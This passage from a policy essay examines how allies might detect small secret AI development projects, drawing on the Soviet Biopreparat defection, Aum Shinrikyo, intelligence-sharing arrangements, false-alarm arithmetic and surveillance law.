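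*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists large, decentralised collections of chips among the things inspectors would have to rule out. It proposes six layers of checks. Three rely on security features in the chips or on devices attached to them, so they work only on chips that inspectors can reach. The other three, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence, could also uncover hidden hardware. A whistleblower doesn't need to know how many chips a project has, only that colleagues are hiding it. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. All six layers are designed for projects that use thousands of chips for months, so they don't cover a project as small as the one in Byrnes's basement example.

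The fewer people a secret project has, the less likely it is that one of them will report it. If each member had a 1-in-500 chance of reporting the project in a given year, a project of 5,000 people would produce about ten reports a year, while a group of five would have a 1 per cent chance of producing one. Several services might then rely on the same frightened member of a small group and mistake that person's repeated account for independent corroboration.

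### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The closest historical case is the Soviet biological weapons programme, because its buildings and purchases did not reveal its purpose either. A laboratory that grows anthrax for a vaccine needs much the same equipment as one that grows it for a weapon. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but provided for no routine inspections. It then built a huge research network, Biopreparat, behind a civilian front. *Biohazard*, Alibek's memoir of helping to run the network, describes secret stockpiles of hundreds of tons of anthrax.

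The West's one strong hint came in 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. The CIA blamed weapons research, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and outsiders could not prove which was true.

In late October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The Spectator (1993) reported that he gave MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, details of the Soviet germ warfare work. He described secret laboratories that employed several thousand scientists and technicians, according to The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*.

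Britain quietly shared the defector's account with the United States. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses internal Soviet papers to trace what followed. President George H. W. Bush did not raise the matter when he met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in December 1989. The British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990. That was more than six months after the defection, and a 90-day training run started at the time of the defection would have finished long before then.

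Soviet officials had used the time to prepare, because they knew what Pasechnik could reveal and expected questions. In January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed sharing a little information with the Americans, but the defence minister objected and the ministry backed down the next day. The day after the protest, the Politburo member responsible for military industry sent Gorbachev a misleading letter. The Americans kept pressing, and in August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, denied that the country had biological weapons. British and American experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before.

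The allies' position improved after the Soviet Union collapsed. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme and gave an assurance that it had ended, according to The Times' *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001). Alibek moved to the United States in 1992, which gave the allies a second senior insider. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States issued the Trilateral Statement. It allowed visits to non-military biological sites at any time, with sampling and interviews, and promised visits to military sites later. Western teams inspected several Russian civilian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited American and British sites in return, including commercial drug plants. But the three governments never agreed on rules for the military visits. The process had stalled by the mid-1990s, and Russia's main military biological laboratories stayed closed to inspectors.

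The allies learned more about Biopreparat from Pasechnik than from years of watching from outside, and sharing his account let them confront Moscow together. But several thousand people had kept the secret for about 15 years before he left. Even with a true account from a senior insider and the backing of two powerful governments, inspectors did not get into the places they most wanted to see.

### Aum Shinrikyo

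Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, is closer to what Byrnes fears, because a few trained scientists did most of its weapons work. They made sarin, a nerve gas, at a compound near Mount Fuji. In June 1994 members released it in Matsumoto, killing seven people. Police at first suspected a local man whose own wife was in a coma from the gas. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains, killing at least 12 people and injuring thousands.

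Several countries had each seen some of the evidence. In September 1993 Australian customs officers in Perth found hydrochloric acid labelled as hand soap in the luggage of Asahara's party, and a court fined two members. The group had bought a remote sheep station in Western Australia, where police later found evidence that it had tested sarin on the animals. In Japan, neighbours complained of fumes from the compound, and in late 1994 police found chemical traces of sarin production in the soil nearby. The group also shopped for equipment in the United States and acquired a military helicopter in Russia. A US Senate inquiry later found that American intelligence agencies had paid the group almost no attention before the subway attack.

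Pooling the fragments of intelligence about Aum might have exposed the group earlier, but nobody abroad had much reason to ask about a Japanese religion. Japanese police were wary of investigating a legally recognised religion, and they were still preparing to raid the compound when the subway attack came. An AI group would be harder to notice because it would not produce fumes or buy tons of chemicals. But Aum spent heavily on anthrax and botulinum toxin and failed to make a working weapon from either. A small group with money and graduates can still fail at difficult science, and such a group may also fail to build brain-like AI.

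### More police, fewer customs officers

Against a project like this, allies would need fewer customs officers and more police, who can question a landlord, a former colleague or a worried relative. Of the four model arrangements, the Proliferation Security Initiative would lose the most usefulness, because it exists to stop shipments and the group could buy its chips locally or already own them. Denial notices would lose nearly as much, because a purchase at home needs no export licence. They could still warn of a refused transfer of software or know-how.

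The Five Eyes would lose the least, since people still send messages. But the alliance's founding agreement excludes the partners' own communications from the exchange, and a small group could easily be in a partner country, in Toronto or Manchester for example. Police have other channels, such as those under the Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty. It requires members to keep a contact point open day and night and lets one member ask another to preserve computer data before it disappears. But these channels are for criminal investigations, and training a model is rarely a crime. Governments would first have to make it one, as the draft treaty would require.

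The information would also be more personal. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers who have worked on restricted subjects and tracking where they work. A licence application mostly concerns a company and its goods, while a file on a researcher might cover travel, bank records, friends and political opinions. An ally that received the file could use it to refuse the researcher a visa or recruit them as a spy.

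False alarms would be common because the signs are so ordinary. Suppose five secret projects employ 50 of the roughly 70,000 people who attend the leading AI conferences. A screening program that flags 90 per cent of those 50 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would pick out 45 members of secret projects and about 700 innocent people. If Byrnes is right that the next idea may come from someone unknown, the search would have to be much wider. Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. Screening 10 million of them at the same error rate would produce about 100,000 false alarms.

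### What the law allows

Many democracies protect people inside their borders from surveillance more strongly than foreigners abroad. In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires a court order to wiretap someone inside the country for intelligence purposes. The government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Five American engineers with no foreign backer would be neither. Police could seek an ordinary warrant, but only with evidence of a crime.

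Allies could be tempted to avoid such limits by watching one another's citizens and exchanging the results. European law restricts this. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's earlier rules on bulk interception lacked adequate safeguards. It accepted Britain's rules for receiving intercepts from foreign services, but warned that governments must not request intercepts from abroad to escape their own obligations.

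Controls on research would raise similar objections. Scher and colleagues cite American export controls on encryption, which lasted until 1996, as a precedent for restricting dangerous AI work. Byrnes cites restrictions on an algorithm as a warning, because they failed to stop it from spreading and a court found them unconstitutional. He thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate small experiments and open publication that discussing it is a waste of time. Scher and colleagues want to ban some research so that governments never have to decide whether to monitor home computers. They doubt that such monitoring would work and consider it morally undesirable even if it did.

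Less intrusive measures could still produce information. In 1994 several governments set up the International Science and Technology Center, which paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research and kept them in touch with foreign colleagues. Allies could offer similar support to AI researchers whose work had become too dangerous to continue, and protect anyone who reported a secret project. Pasechnik needed a country that would take him in. An engineer in a group of five would probably need the same assurance of refuge before speaking, since the other four would soon guess who had talked.
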